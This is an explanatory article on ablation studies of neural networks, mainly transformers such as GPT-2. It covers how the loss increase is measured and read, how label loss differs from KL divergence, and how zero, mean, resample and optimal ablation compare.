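# What Ablation Loss Tells Us About a Model's Reliance on Its Parts

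## What is ablation, and what does it mean for a model to rely on a part?

Ablation is a method for studying a trained neural network by disabling one part of it. The experimenter chooses a component, which may be anything from a single neuron to a whole layer, and replaces its output while the network processes some text, so that the output no longer carries its normal information. The experimenter then records how much worse the network's predictions become. Researchers usually interpret this damage as the network's reliance on that component. How accurate that interpretation is depends partly on what "reliance" means, and people use the word for at least four different claims.

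Engineers who propose a new architecture often train it with and without some module to show that the module is worth having, and they also call this an ablation study. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) distinguishes this after-the-fact justification of design choices from ablation that probes the inner structure of a trained model. The two methods can give different results because a network trained without the module may learn to do the same work in another way, whereas a network that loses the module after training has only its existing weights to work with.

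### From brain lesions to neural networks

Ablation comes from neuroscience. In the 1820s, the French physician Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and watched what changed. Verma and Kumar (2022), in *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*, recount that the animals lost coordination and balance when he removed the cerebellum, and movement and judgment when he removed the cerebrum. Flourens concluded that cognitive functions are spread across the whole cerebrum. Paul Broca reached the opposite conclusion in 1861. His patient, nicknamed Tan, understood speech but could say almost nothing except the word "tan," and the autopsy showed a lesion in the left frontal lobe. According to *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb*, a debate in 1881 seemed to settle the dispute in favor of localized functions, but some researchers continued to regard the cortex as interchangeable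 tissue.

Researchers who conduct such studies assume that if damage to a region impairs a behavior, the region helps to produce that behavior (*Causal Abstraction*, 2023). *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes how researchers in the 1980s disabled units of artificial networks at random and found "graceful degradation," a gradual rather than abrupt decline in performance. Targeted ablation of particular units came later. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) applied the neuroscientific approach to two image-recognition networks, and also trained the damaged networks further to see whether they recovered.

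The effects of damage are much easier to study in networks than in people. Researchers cannot control the size or location of a lesion caused by a stroke, and *Structure–function relationships across scales* adds that data from before the injury are often missing and that the brain may reorganize itself to compensate. With a network, the experimenter chooses exactly which component to ablate and runs the intact and damaged versions on identical inputs, while the remaining weights stay unchanged.

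### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the work on ablating language models concerns transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it predicts the token that comes next. For every position the model holds a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer then adds something to it:

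new vector = old vector + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It consists of the original encoding plus everything the components have added so far. Later components take their input from the stream, which does no processing of its own.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens, forms a weighted sum of vectors derived from them, and adds the result to the stream. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs are added together, so an experimenter can remove one head without changing the others in that layer. GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019 that is still a standard test model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers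 label its heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the stream. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons' activations. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

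Normalization layers come before these blocks and before the final output. In GPT-2, layer normalization subtracts the vector's mean, divides by the size of the remainder, and applies a learned linear transformation. Although the stream is a plain sum, ablating a large term changes the divisor, which changes the scale at which later components receive every remaining term. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by their sum gives the predicted probabilities.

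Many recent models replace the MLP block, in some or all layers, with a mixture of experts. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives the standard form. A layer contains n separate feed-forward networks, the experts, and a small router that scores each of them for the token at hand. Only the k experts with the highest scores run, and the layer's output is their weighted sum:

y = Σ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h), over the k selected experts

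Here h is the token's vector, Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(h) is the weight the router gives that expert. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and runs 8 per layer for each token, so about 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters are active at a time. Some designs add an expert that is always active, and *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes that the router may also choose experts once per sequence or per document.

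Ablating an expert differs from ablating an ordinary MLP block because removing the expert has no direct effect at positions where the router doesn't select it. If the router of Qwen3-30B-A3B chose experts evenly, each expert would run on one token in sixteen, and averaging over all tokens would dilute the damage accordingly.

### Loss, nats and perplexity

The usual measure of damage is the loss that language models minimize in training. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define the next-token cross-entropy loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all T positions in the text:

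L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(correct token)

Loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If a model gives the correct token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69 nats, and if it gives a probability of 1 in 100, the loss is 4.6 nats. When the loss rises by one nat, the correct token's probability falls to 1/e, or about 37 percent, of its former value. For a loss averaged over many tokens, the geometric mean of the correct tokens' probabilities falls by the same factor.

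Perplexity expresses the average loss on another scale, as e raised to the power of that loss. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Adding to the loss multiplies the perplexity, so an increase of 0.1 nats would multiply a perplexity of 20 by about 1.105, raising it to 22.1. Guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary gives a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats.

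Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing the perplexities of models that split text into tokens differently. The warning also applies to comparing the ablation losses of two such models, but not to comparing a model with its own ablated version, since both use the same tokens.

### The loss increase

The number that comes out of an ablation experiment is a difference. For a component c,

ΔL(c) = L(model with c ablated) − L(intact model)

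with both losses taken on the same data. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use a formula of this kind and spell out two conditions on it. The ablated model should differ from the original only in the value of the component, with all other parts held fixed, and the replacement value should contain no information about the current input. Li and Janson themselves count the loss against the intact model's own predictions. The common alternative, which the formula above follows, counts it against the tokens that actually occur in the text. Measured that way, the difference can be negative: some components make the predictions on a given text worse, and the loss falls when they are gone.

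Three replacement values are widely used. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over a chosen set of inputs. Resample ablation sets it to the component's output on another, randomly drawn input. All three meet the condition that the replacement carry no information about the current input, but they can increase the loss by very different amounts for the same component.

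### A standard test case: indirect object identification

Much of what researchers know about ablation comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). The task is to predict the name of the person who receives an object rather than repeat the name of the giver. For example, the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" should be completed with "John." In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built IOI prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with random names, places and objects, to find the components of GPT-2 small that solve the task.

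Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name, and the correct name ranked higher 99.3 percent of the time. The average probability of the correct name was only 49 percent, because the model also assigns probability to continuations that are not names. The logit difference isolates the choice between the two names, whereas the cross-entropy loss also depends on the probability of other continuations. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses IOI as a benchmark, reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent for the same model. Wang and colleagues checked only which of the two names ranked higher, so the later figure is probably lower because of stricter scoring and different prompts.

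Their proposed solution has three steps: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They attribute these steps to different groups of attention heads, 26 heads in all. The name-mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 carry out the final step and are the group that matters most for ablation.

Wang and colleagues found the name movers by intervening on one head at a time. They replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with what the same head produces when the sentence contains three unrelated names, and kept the other heads at their original values. For most heads, the swap barely changed the logit difference. It dropped sharply for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 and rose for 10.7 and 11.10, which means that the last two normally push against the correct answer.

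Tests other than ablation also supported this interpretation, so the evidence for what these heads do is unusually good. At the last position of the prompt, the name movers placed an average of 59 percent of their attention on the correct name. To check that they copy names in general, the team took the vector at a name's position and computed what each head would output if it attended only to that name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

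### Four claims behind "the model relies on this part"

Someone who writes that GPT-2 small relies on head 9.9 to complete these sentences may mean several things.

The weakest claim is that the model uses the head in normal operation, meaning that the head's output affects the prediction. Establishing even this requires an intervention. Researchers can often train a small classifier to recover a fact, such as whether a noun is plural, from a network's internal vectors, but Millière and Buckner point out that this shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. The swapping experiment on the name movers does show use, because changing those heads' output changed the answer.

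The claim that an intact model fails without a part is stronger than the claim that it uses the part. Ablation tests the stronger claim most directly, and it matches the usual definition of reliance, which is how far a given trained model's performance depends on a component when all other weights are held fixed. A model can use a part without needing it, as Wang and colleagues illustrate with an imaginary model in which two identical circuits run side by side and either one is enough to produce the right answer. Both circuits take part in every computation, but ablating just one leaves the output unchanged, so the loss rises only when both are removed. This is called redundancy, which means that several components can supply the same information or function. Real models have it too. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent,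 because other heads took over their role.

A large loss increase shows that no other component made up for the missing part within the same run, using the weights it already had. It does not show that nothing else could ever replace the part. Testing whether the model could learn to do without it requires further training, which is why *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* added a recovery phase to its experiments. Doctors who examine a patient long after a brain injury face the opposite problem, because the patient may already have compensated for the injury.

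Finally, the claim may be that the part serves one particular function. Verma and Kumar distinguish this functional specificity from necessity and describe the evidence neurologists look for. If damage to one area impairs speech, that is a single dissociation. If damage to another area in another patient impairs a different function, the two cases form a double dissociation and give more confidence that the functions are distinct and sit in different places. The second case matters because a deficit in one task alone might only mean that the task is hard and suffers first from any damage.

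For a network, the corresponding property is specialization. A specialized component serves a narrow function, so removing it harms some inputs or tasks much more than others. An average loss increase cannot show whether a component is specialized, because an average increase of 0.1 nats may come from a rise of 10 nats on one token in a hundred or from a rise of 0.1 nats on every token. Specialization is also hard to establish for individual neurons because, as Millière and Buckner note, a neuron often helps represent several unrelated concepts. Even if removing a neuron harms one task, the neuron may also serve others.

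A large increase in loss may also have little to do with the component's function. A model is fragile if small internal disturbances tend to greatly reduce its performance, whatever their content. In a fragile model, an arbitrary change of similar size at the same place might do as much harm as the ablation.

One number therefore can't settle all four claims. The loss increase is evidence of whether the model, with its other weights fixed, needs the part on the data tested. The model can use a part constantly even if ablating it doesn't increase the loss. Experimenters have to ablate other components along with the part, or train the damaged model further, to learn whether the part is replaceable. They have to compare the damage across different inputs to learn whether it is specialized.

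## How should a loss increase in nats be read?

If ablating a component raises the average loss by 0.02 nats, the geometric mean probability of the correct tokens falls by about 2 percent. Log-probabilities add up along a text, so over 1,000 tokens the same average increase amounts to 20 nats, and the passage becomes about 485 million times less probable. The second figure sounds far worse than the first, but both describe the same damage. A reader can't tell from either figure where in the text the loss rose, whether the model now gives wrong answers or only less confident ones, or whether 0.02 nats is a lot for that model.

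### What an average over tokens hides

The 20 nats in this example could be spread across the tokens in many ways. The loss might rise by 0.02 nats on every token, which would lower a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.49. Or it might rise by 2 nats on ten tokens and stay the same on the other 990, in which case a probability of 0.50 on one of the ten would fall to 0.07. In the first case the component contributes a little everywhere, while in the second it matters only in rare situations, but a great deal in those.

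Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a handful of tokens can also dominate the average. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the variable divisor in GPT-2's normalization layers with a fixed number, one layer at a time, while fine-tuning the model. The retraining makes this different from ablation, but the averaging problem is the same. On 10.2 million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, the mean loss was 2.44 nats for the original GPT-2 XL and 130.2 for the altered model. The median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. Three of the 10,000 text samples caused the whole jump in the mean. They contained tokens or token sequences that were absent from the fine-tuning data, such as certain uses of tabs, and the loss on some tokens reached the millions. On a filtered version of the collection without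 such tokens, the two models differed by 0.025 nats.

### Cancellation and negative increases

An ablation usually raises the loss on some tokens and lowers it on others. If it raises the loss by 0.50 nats on half the tokens and lowers it by 0.46 nats on the other half, the mean increase is again 0.02, although the loss on every token has changed by about half a nat. The mean absolute change is 0.48. The signed average measures how much the component helps on balance, and the absolute average measures how much it affects the predictions. Ablating a component that only added noise could give a signed average of zero and a large absolute average.

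When the signed average is negative, the model predicts the test text better without the component. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 small, which lower the logit of the correct name in the IOI task, may give this result. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched three language models of about 3 billion parameters for sets of up to three attention heads whose zero ablation improves accuracy on a task. Because some head among hundreds will always look harmful by chance, they chose the heads on one set of examples and measured the gain on another. Accuracy improved for all twelve combinations of model and task. Most gains were between 1 and 3 percentage points, but SmolLM3's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 70.4 to 83.5 percent.

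Heads whose ablation lowers the loss need not be defects that training failed to remove, as Nguyen and colleagues show with a small mathematical model. Their model learns two tasks that share an input feature. Task A requires ignoring the feature, and task B requires multiplying it by a number a. A single weight has to serve both tasks, and the best compromise is a/2, which leaves a squared error of a²/4 on each. Training concentrates this weight in particular heads. Ablating them cuts the error on task A to zero but raises the error on task B to a², so the average error doubles from a²/4 to a²/2. The heads were harmful on task A even though training had found the best solution for the two tasks together. This is one possible explanation, and Nguyen and colleagues do not establish that it accounts for the gains in the real models. Still, because of this possibility, a drop in loss on one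 kind of text is weak evidence that the model would perform better overall without the component.

### Real labels or the intact model's predictions

An experimenter can compare the ablated model's predictions with the tokens that actually occur in the text or with the predictions of the intact model. The relation between the two measures follows from a short derivation. For a given context, let q be the true distribution of the next token, p the intact model's prediction and p' the ablated model's prediction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is

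KL(q‖p) = Σ q ln(q/p)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is the average number of nats by which p does worse than q at predicting tokens drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The intact model's expected loss on real tokens splits into two parts:

−Σ q ln p = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q) is the entropy of the true distribution, the loss that even a perfect predictor would incur. The ablated model's loss contains the same H(q), so it cancels in the difference:

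expected ΔL = KL(q‖p') − KL(q‖p)

The ablation thus raises the label loss by as much as it moves the model further from the truth. If the intact model is perfect, so that q equals p, the last term vanishes and the increase is KL(p‖p'), the divergence of the ablated model from the intact one. The same holds if the experimenter draws the labels from the intact model. Otherwise the two measures differ by

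ΔL − KL(p‖p') = Σ (q − p) ln(p/p')

They disagree, in other words, when the ablation shifts probability between tokens that the intact model had already over- or underrated.

Label loss and KL divergence from the intact model can differ even on whether an ablation does damage. Suppose a token follows 70 percent of the time, and the ablation lowers the model's probability for it from 90 percent to 70 percent. The expected label loss falls by 0.154 nats because the ablation has corrected an overconfident prediction. The KL divergence from the intact model is 0.116 nats, which would count as damage.

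Li and Janson prefer the divergence, partly because it requires less data. A text supplies only one next token per context, while the intact model supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so the divergence can be estimated with much less noise. They also argue that explaining a model includes explaining its mistakes. A reduced version of a model can score better than the original on the labels of a narrow task if the original gives up some performance there to predict other text better, but it can never match the original's predictions more closely than the original does. They concede that the intact model may be a poor stand-in for the truth. Larger models predict text better than GPT-2 by more than one nat per token, so GPT-2 must be at least that far from the true distribution, a large error compared with the effect of a typical head.

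The choice between label loss and divergence depends on the claim being made. Label loss is evidence of whether the component helps the model predict text, while divergence is evidence of whether it affects the model's output, for better or worse. An experimenter who has run the original and ablated models can compute both without further runs.

### Lost confidence and lost evidence

Loss can rise even when the model has lost no information about the answer. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and gives the correct one a probability of 0.95. The logit difference is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. If an ablation halves it to 1.47, the probability falls to 0.81 and the loss rises by 0.155 nats. The model still ranks the correct token first, and its top token would stay the same on any other prompt where the ablation halved the logit difference.

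An ablation produces almost the same average rise, 0.160 nats, if it leaves three quarters of the prompts untouched and lowers the correct token's probability from 0.95 to 0.50 on the rest, making one wrong token equally likely. On those prompts, the model has lost the evidence needed to pick the correct token. One way to distinguish this from the uniform case is to multiply all the ablated model's logits by a single constant, fitted on separate text. Doubling the logits would undo all the damage in the uniform case, but no constant can restore the correct answers where two tokens are equally likely.

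When a model is 95 percent confident in a token and that token is correct, halving the logits raises the loss by 0.155 nats. If the model is well calibrated, the token is wrong one time in twenty, and halving the logits then lowers the loss by 1.32 nats. The expected increase in loss is therefore only 0.082 nats.

Language models contain neurons that work in much this way. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons," which earlier researchers had noticed in the last MLP block of GPT-2 because they have large output weights but hardly any direct influence on the logits. The matrix that converts the final vector into logits almost ignores about a dozen of the 768 directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream, and entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions. Their output makes the vector longer without favoring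 any token. The final normalization layer then divides everything by a larger number, all the logits shrink, and the prediction becomes less confident. (The same division can also offset some of the damage from ablating other components.)

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated single neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text, once normally and once with the divisor held at its original value. For 100 random neurons, the two versions had about the same effect on the loss. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all. They averaged absolute changes in loss, which matters for neurons whose effects vary in sign. One of the strongest neurons slightly increases the loss when the model is right but keeps it from spiking when the model is confidently wrong, as when it predicted "otherapy" after the token "Mes." Preventing this neuron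 from rising above its average activation reverses both effects, which would partly cancel in a signed average.

Later experiments support the mechanism but raise doubts that these neurons affect only confidence. When Baroni and colleagues mean-ablated the top three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium, the loss rose in the original model but did not change in the version with fixed divisors, as the explanation predicts. *INTRYGUE* (2026) reports that mean-ablating 30 entropy neurons consistently made a model's answers to questions more confident, while ablating 50 random neurons in the same layer changed almost nothing. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts with false statements, such as that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, and then had them complete the same sentence. In Phi-1.5, ablating 12 entropy neurons changed few answers, but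 the changes were mostly toward copying the false statement. Among prompts where the model had at first given neither the true nor the false answer, 2.5 percent switched to the false one, compared with 0.3 percent for random sets of neurons. These neurons also do not explain every difference in confidence, since *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds largely the same ones in models before and after post-training, although the models' confidence differs.

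### Loss, logit difference, probability and accuracy

Researchers also measure ablation damage by the probability of the correct token, the logit difference between the correct token and a chosen wrong one, or the share of correct answers. These measures can rank the same ablations in different orders. The table shows the correct token's probability before and after each of three ablations, where the model chooses between two tokens.

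| | 0.95 → 0.81 | 0.55 → 0.45 | 0.001 → 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in label loss (nats) | 0.155 | 0.201 | 2.303 |
| KL from the intact model (nats) | 0.082 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Fall in probability | 0.137 | 0.100 | 0.0009 |
| Fall in logit difference | 1.47 | 0.40 | 2.30 |
| Correct answer lost? | no | yes | no |

Accuracy changes only in the middle case, where a small shift happens to cross the 50 percent line. Most of the increase in label loss comes from the last case, where the model was already wrong and became slightly more certain of its wrong answer. That case adds little to KL divergence because the intact model already gave the correct token almost no probability.

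Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared several of these metrics. They did the reverse of ablation, running GPT-2 small on an altered IOI prompt and restoring one head's output from the original prompt to see how much of the correct behavior came back. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. With the logit difference, they found both heads that work against the correct answer, 10.7 and 11.10. With probability, they missed 11.10 because the alteration had already reduced the correct name's average probability to 0.03. No head could lower it by more than that, and the threshold for detection was a drop of 0.027. When they replaced all the names, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither head was detectable with this metric.

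They recommend the logit difference for finding components that serve a specific task, because it excludes heads that raise the logits of all names equally. This requires a definite wrong answer to compare with, which ordinary text lacks at most positions. A model could also become much worse at continuing a sentence while the gap between two tokens stayed the same. Label loss and KL divergence are better measures of general reliance because they depend on the whole prediction.

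### Why equal increases are not always equal damage

An increase of 0.1 nats multiplies the correct tokens' probabilities by the same factor in every model. It does not set every model back by the same amount, because improvements get harder as the loss falls. *The Journey Matters* (2025) uses the standard relation for models of a fixed size, in which the logarithm of the loss falls linearly with the logarithm of the training compute C. If α is the slope of that line, a model whose loss rises from L to L' performs like one trained with a fraction of its compute:

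C'/C = (L/L')^(1/α)

If α = 0.05, for example, a model whose loss rises from 3.0 to 3.1 nats performs like one trained with 52 percent of its compute, and a model whose loss rises from 2.0 to 2.1 nats performs like one trained with 38 percent. Many fitted curves also include a constant for the loss that no model can eliminate, which widens the gap between the two models. If that constant were 1.5 nats, the avoidable loss would grow by 7 percent in the weaker model and by 20 percent in the stronger one.

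Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of conversion to GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximately rewrites a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a large set. The researchers replaced GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the model, with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features. The resulting loss corresponded to that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

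Earlier studies had expressed such damage as a percentage of the loss caused by setting the activations to zero. By that measure, the same autoencoder recovers 98.2 percent of the loss. Gao and colleagues point out that zeroing the whole residual stream does so much harm that even a very poor reconstruction scores well against it. If zeroing raised the loss by 10 nats, for instance, a 98.2 percent recovery would still leave an increase of 0.18 nats. Reporting the damage from one head as a share of the damage from destroying a whole layer can mislead in the same way.

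Converting a loss increase to compute requires a series of models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute, which few researchers have for the model they study. The conversion also matches models only by average loss. A model trained with less compute tends to be somewhat worse at many things, while an ablated model may have lost one ability entirely and kept the rest.

The starting loss also matters within a single training run. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) zero-ablated each of the 16 heads of a small transformer before, during and after an abrupt transition in its training. Before the transition, ablating any one head raised the loss by at most 0.02 nats. During it, ablating the most important head raised the loss by 1.4 to 1.7 nats, depending on the version of the task, and afterward ablating any one head in the first layer raised it by 3.1 to 3.7 nats. The heads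 had taken on new functions by then, but the model had also gained abilities that ablation could destroy. The loss increases alone are not enough to separate these two explanations.

### What to report besides the mean

To interpret a mean increase, a reader needs the intact model's loss on the same text and, just as much, the distribution of the changes over tokens. The even pattern would be distinguishable from the uneven one given a few percentiles, the share of tokens that improved, and the share of the total increase that comes from the worst 1 percent of tokens. These figures would also have revealed the three samples that distorted GPT-2 XL's average. The mean absolute change helps show whether increases and decreases cancelled out, and the KL divergence from the intact model shows how far the predictions moved, whether or not they got worse.

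The mean increase also needs a confidence interval. Since both models process the same tokens, the experimenter should subtract the losses token by token and calculate the uncertainty from the differences, which vary far less than the losses. The interval's width depends on how the increase is spread across tokens. If the loss rises by 2 nats on ten of 1,000 tokens and doesn't change on the rest, the mean increase is 0.02 nats. Assuming the tokens are independent, the standard error is 0.0063 nats and the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.008 to 0.032. Neighboring tokens usually aren't independent, because a passage that depends on the component tends to contain several affected tokens. Resampling whole documents rather than single tokens accounts for this and normally gives a wider interval.

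## Why do zero, mean and resample ablation give different answers?

Suppose a component outputs 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half. The rest of the model subtracts 5, so the intact model outputs −1 or +1. If damage is the average squared difference between the ablated and intact outputs, it is 26 for zero ablation, 2 for resample ablation and 1 for mean ablation. The component carries the same information in all three experiments, but each method replaces its output differently, and the damage depends on the replacement as well as on the missing information.

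### What each method puts in the component's place

Two other methods are useful for comparison. Counterfactual ablation replaces the component's output with its output on an altered version of the same input, such as an IOI prompt with different names. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, replaces the output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. In the table, A(x) is the component's output on input x, π(x) is the altered version of x, and X′ is a random input from the reference distribution. The reference distribution is the set of inputs from which the experimenter computes or draws the replacement.

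| Method | Replacement for A(x) | Question it answers | Loss in the 4-or-6 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | How well does the model do if the component adds nothing? | 26 |
| Mean | average of A(X′) | How well does it do if the component always adds its average output? | 1 |
| Resample | A(X′) | How well does it do if the component's output belongs to another input? | 2 |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)) | How well does it do if the output belongs to the same input with one detail changed? | 0 to 4 |
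| Optimal | best constant a* | How well can it do if the component carries no information about the input? | 1 |

Zero ablation is off by 4 or by 6, so its average squared error is 26, the mean of 16 and 36. Mean ablation inserts 5 and is always off by 1, so its average squared error is 1. Resample ablation draws the right value half the time and is otherwise off by 2, so its average squared error is 2. For counterfactual ablation, the average depends on how the experimenter pairs the inputs. It is 4 if the altered input always has the other value and 0 if it always has the same one.

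For any constant a, the average loss in this model is

variance of A + (a − mean of A)² = 1 + (a − 5)²

The mean is therefore the best constant, and zero ablation gives a loss that is higher by 25, the square of the mean. Resample ablation gives a loss of twice the variance because the original and the replacement both vary. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the same distinction for attention heads, where zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

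A component's average output carries no information about the current input, but the model may still need it. In the toy model, the later part subtracts 5 to cancel the roughly 5 that the component adds. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) points out that zero ablation in a transformer is equivalent to deleting the component, because components add their outputs to the residual stream. Mean ablation is equivalent to replacing the component with a fixed vector. An engineer who plans to delete a head without replacing it therefore has good reason to care about the zero-ablation loss, which is 26 in the toy model.

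Zero and mean ablation should nearly agree when a unit's average output is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tests this on seven language models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, it ablates the 1 percent of units that respond most to it and measures how much worse the model becomes at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. In five models, whose average activations were around 0.0001 or smaller, the drops in performance under the two methods had a correlation of 0.988 or higher. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations often differ significantly from zero. The choice of method therefore matters more for the many ablation studies of GPT-2 than it might for work on other models.

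Zero and mean ablation can also agree for attention heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares them on the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Performance dropped by 40.6 percent with zero ablation and 36.3 percent with mean ablation, a difference smaller than the standard deviation across samples. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments, but it treats zero as an arbitrary value for the model and repeats those experiments with mean ablation as a check.

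### When the average is a value the model never sees

Mean ablation works well in the 4-or-6 model because the later computation is linear. Suppose instead that a component outputs +1 or −1 equally often and a later part squares the result. The intact model always outputs 1, so the sign makes no difference. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average, 0, so the later part outputs 0, which it never does normally. This raises the loss by 1, even though the ablation removed only information the model didn't use. Resample ablation doesn't raise the loss, and neither does fixing the component at +1. If further layers used the square, they could respond to that 0 in almost any way, because no training example produced it.

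Whether mean or resample ablation does more damage depends on the shape of the loss. Let g(a) be the average loss when the experimenter sets the component to a. Mean ablation gives the value of g at the component's average output, while resample ablation gives the average of g over its outputs. If g curves upward everywhere, the loss under mean ablation is no larger than the loss under resample ablation, by Jensen's inequality. This holds in the 4-or-6 model, where g(5) is 1 and the average of g(4) and g(6) is 2. In the squaring model, g(a) = (a² − 1)² has a hump at 0, and mean ablation gives the larger loss.

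### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the harm from losing information about the current input. Spoofing is the harm from false information inserted by the replacement. The replacement may make the model process the input as if it were a different input. It may also conflict with what the other components carry, so later components receive a combination unlike anything in training.

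Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs that depends on one component to distinguish them. If the component's information disappeared, a sensible model would give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model assigns a probability of 1 to the wrong label, and the loss is infinite.

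In the 4-or-6 model, deletion raises the loss by 1, because the best output without the information is 0, halfway between the two correct outputs. Beyond this, resample ablation adds 1 by inserting the wrong value half the time, and zero ablation adds 25 by inserting a value far from either. In the squaring model, deletion doesn't raise the loss, so all the added loss from mean ablation is due to spoofing.

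A replacement can lie outside the normal range of activations without causing spoofing. The component in the 4-or-6 model never normally outputs 5, but the later part turns 5 into a reasonable compromise. Li and Janson add that almost any change to a single component creates an abnormal combination of values, since the neurons in a layer nearly determine one another's values. The harm depends on what later components do with that combination.

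Training the model with dropout, which sets random parts of the network to zero, can reduce spoofing. Later components learn to treat a zero as missing information, so zero ablation mostly measures the effect of deleting that information. But dropout also encourages the network to spread the same computation over many components, so the experimenter accurately measures a different, more redundant model.

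### The smallest possible loss increase

Every replacement that carries no information about the input causes full deletion. Li and Janson therefore look for the replacement that adds the least spoofing, and they prove that some constant always achieves this minimum.

Let R be any replacement that is independent of the input. It may be a constant, as in zero and mean ablation, or random, as in resample ablation. As before, g(a) is the average loss over inputs when the component is set to a. Because R is independent of the input, knowing that R equals a doesn't change which inputs are likely, so the expected loss in that case is g(a). Averaging over the possible values of R gives

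loss with R = average of g(R) ≥ minimum of g = g(a*)

The inequality holds because an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. Subtracting the intact model's loss from both sides gives the same inequality for loss increases. The proof assumes the same inputs and loss measure throughout. It doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because the replacement value in that method depends on the current input and may contain some of its information.

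In a real network, a* has no exact formula. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent, so their figures may still be slightly above the true minimum. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives an approximate formula for single units by fitting a parabola to the loss around the unit's normal activation on each input. If aᵢ is the activation on input i, and bᵢ and hᵢ are the slope and curvature of the loss there, the best constant is

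c* = Σ hᵢaᵢ / Σ hᵢ − Σ bᵢ / Σ hᵢ

The first term is an average that gives more weight to inputs where the loss is sensitive to the unit, and the second corrects for the slopes. If the curvatures are equal and the slopes cancel, as in the 4-or-6 model, c* is the ordinary mean. The approximation can fail far from the normal activations. In the squaring model, the slopes at +1 and −1 are both 0 and the curvatures are equal, so the formula returns 0, which is the worst value between −1 and +1.

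To compare the methods on a real model, Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the IOI task and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. They also tested a variant of mean ablation that averages over prompts with altered names.

| | Zero | Resample | Mean | Mean over altered prompts | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
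| Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's loss, median component | 11.1% | 17.7% | 33.0% | 31.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
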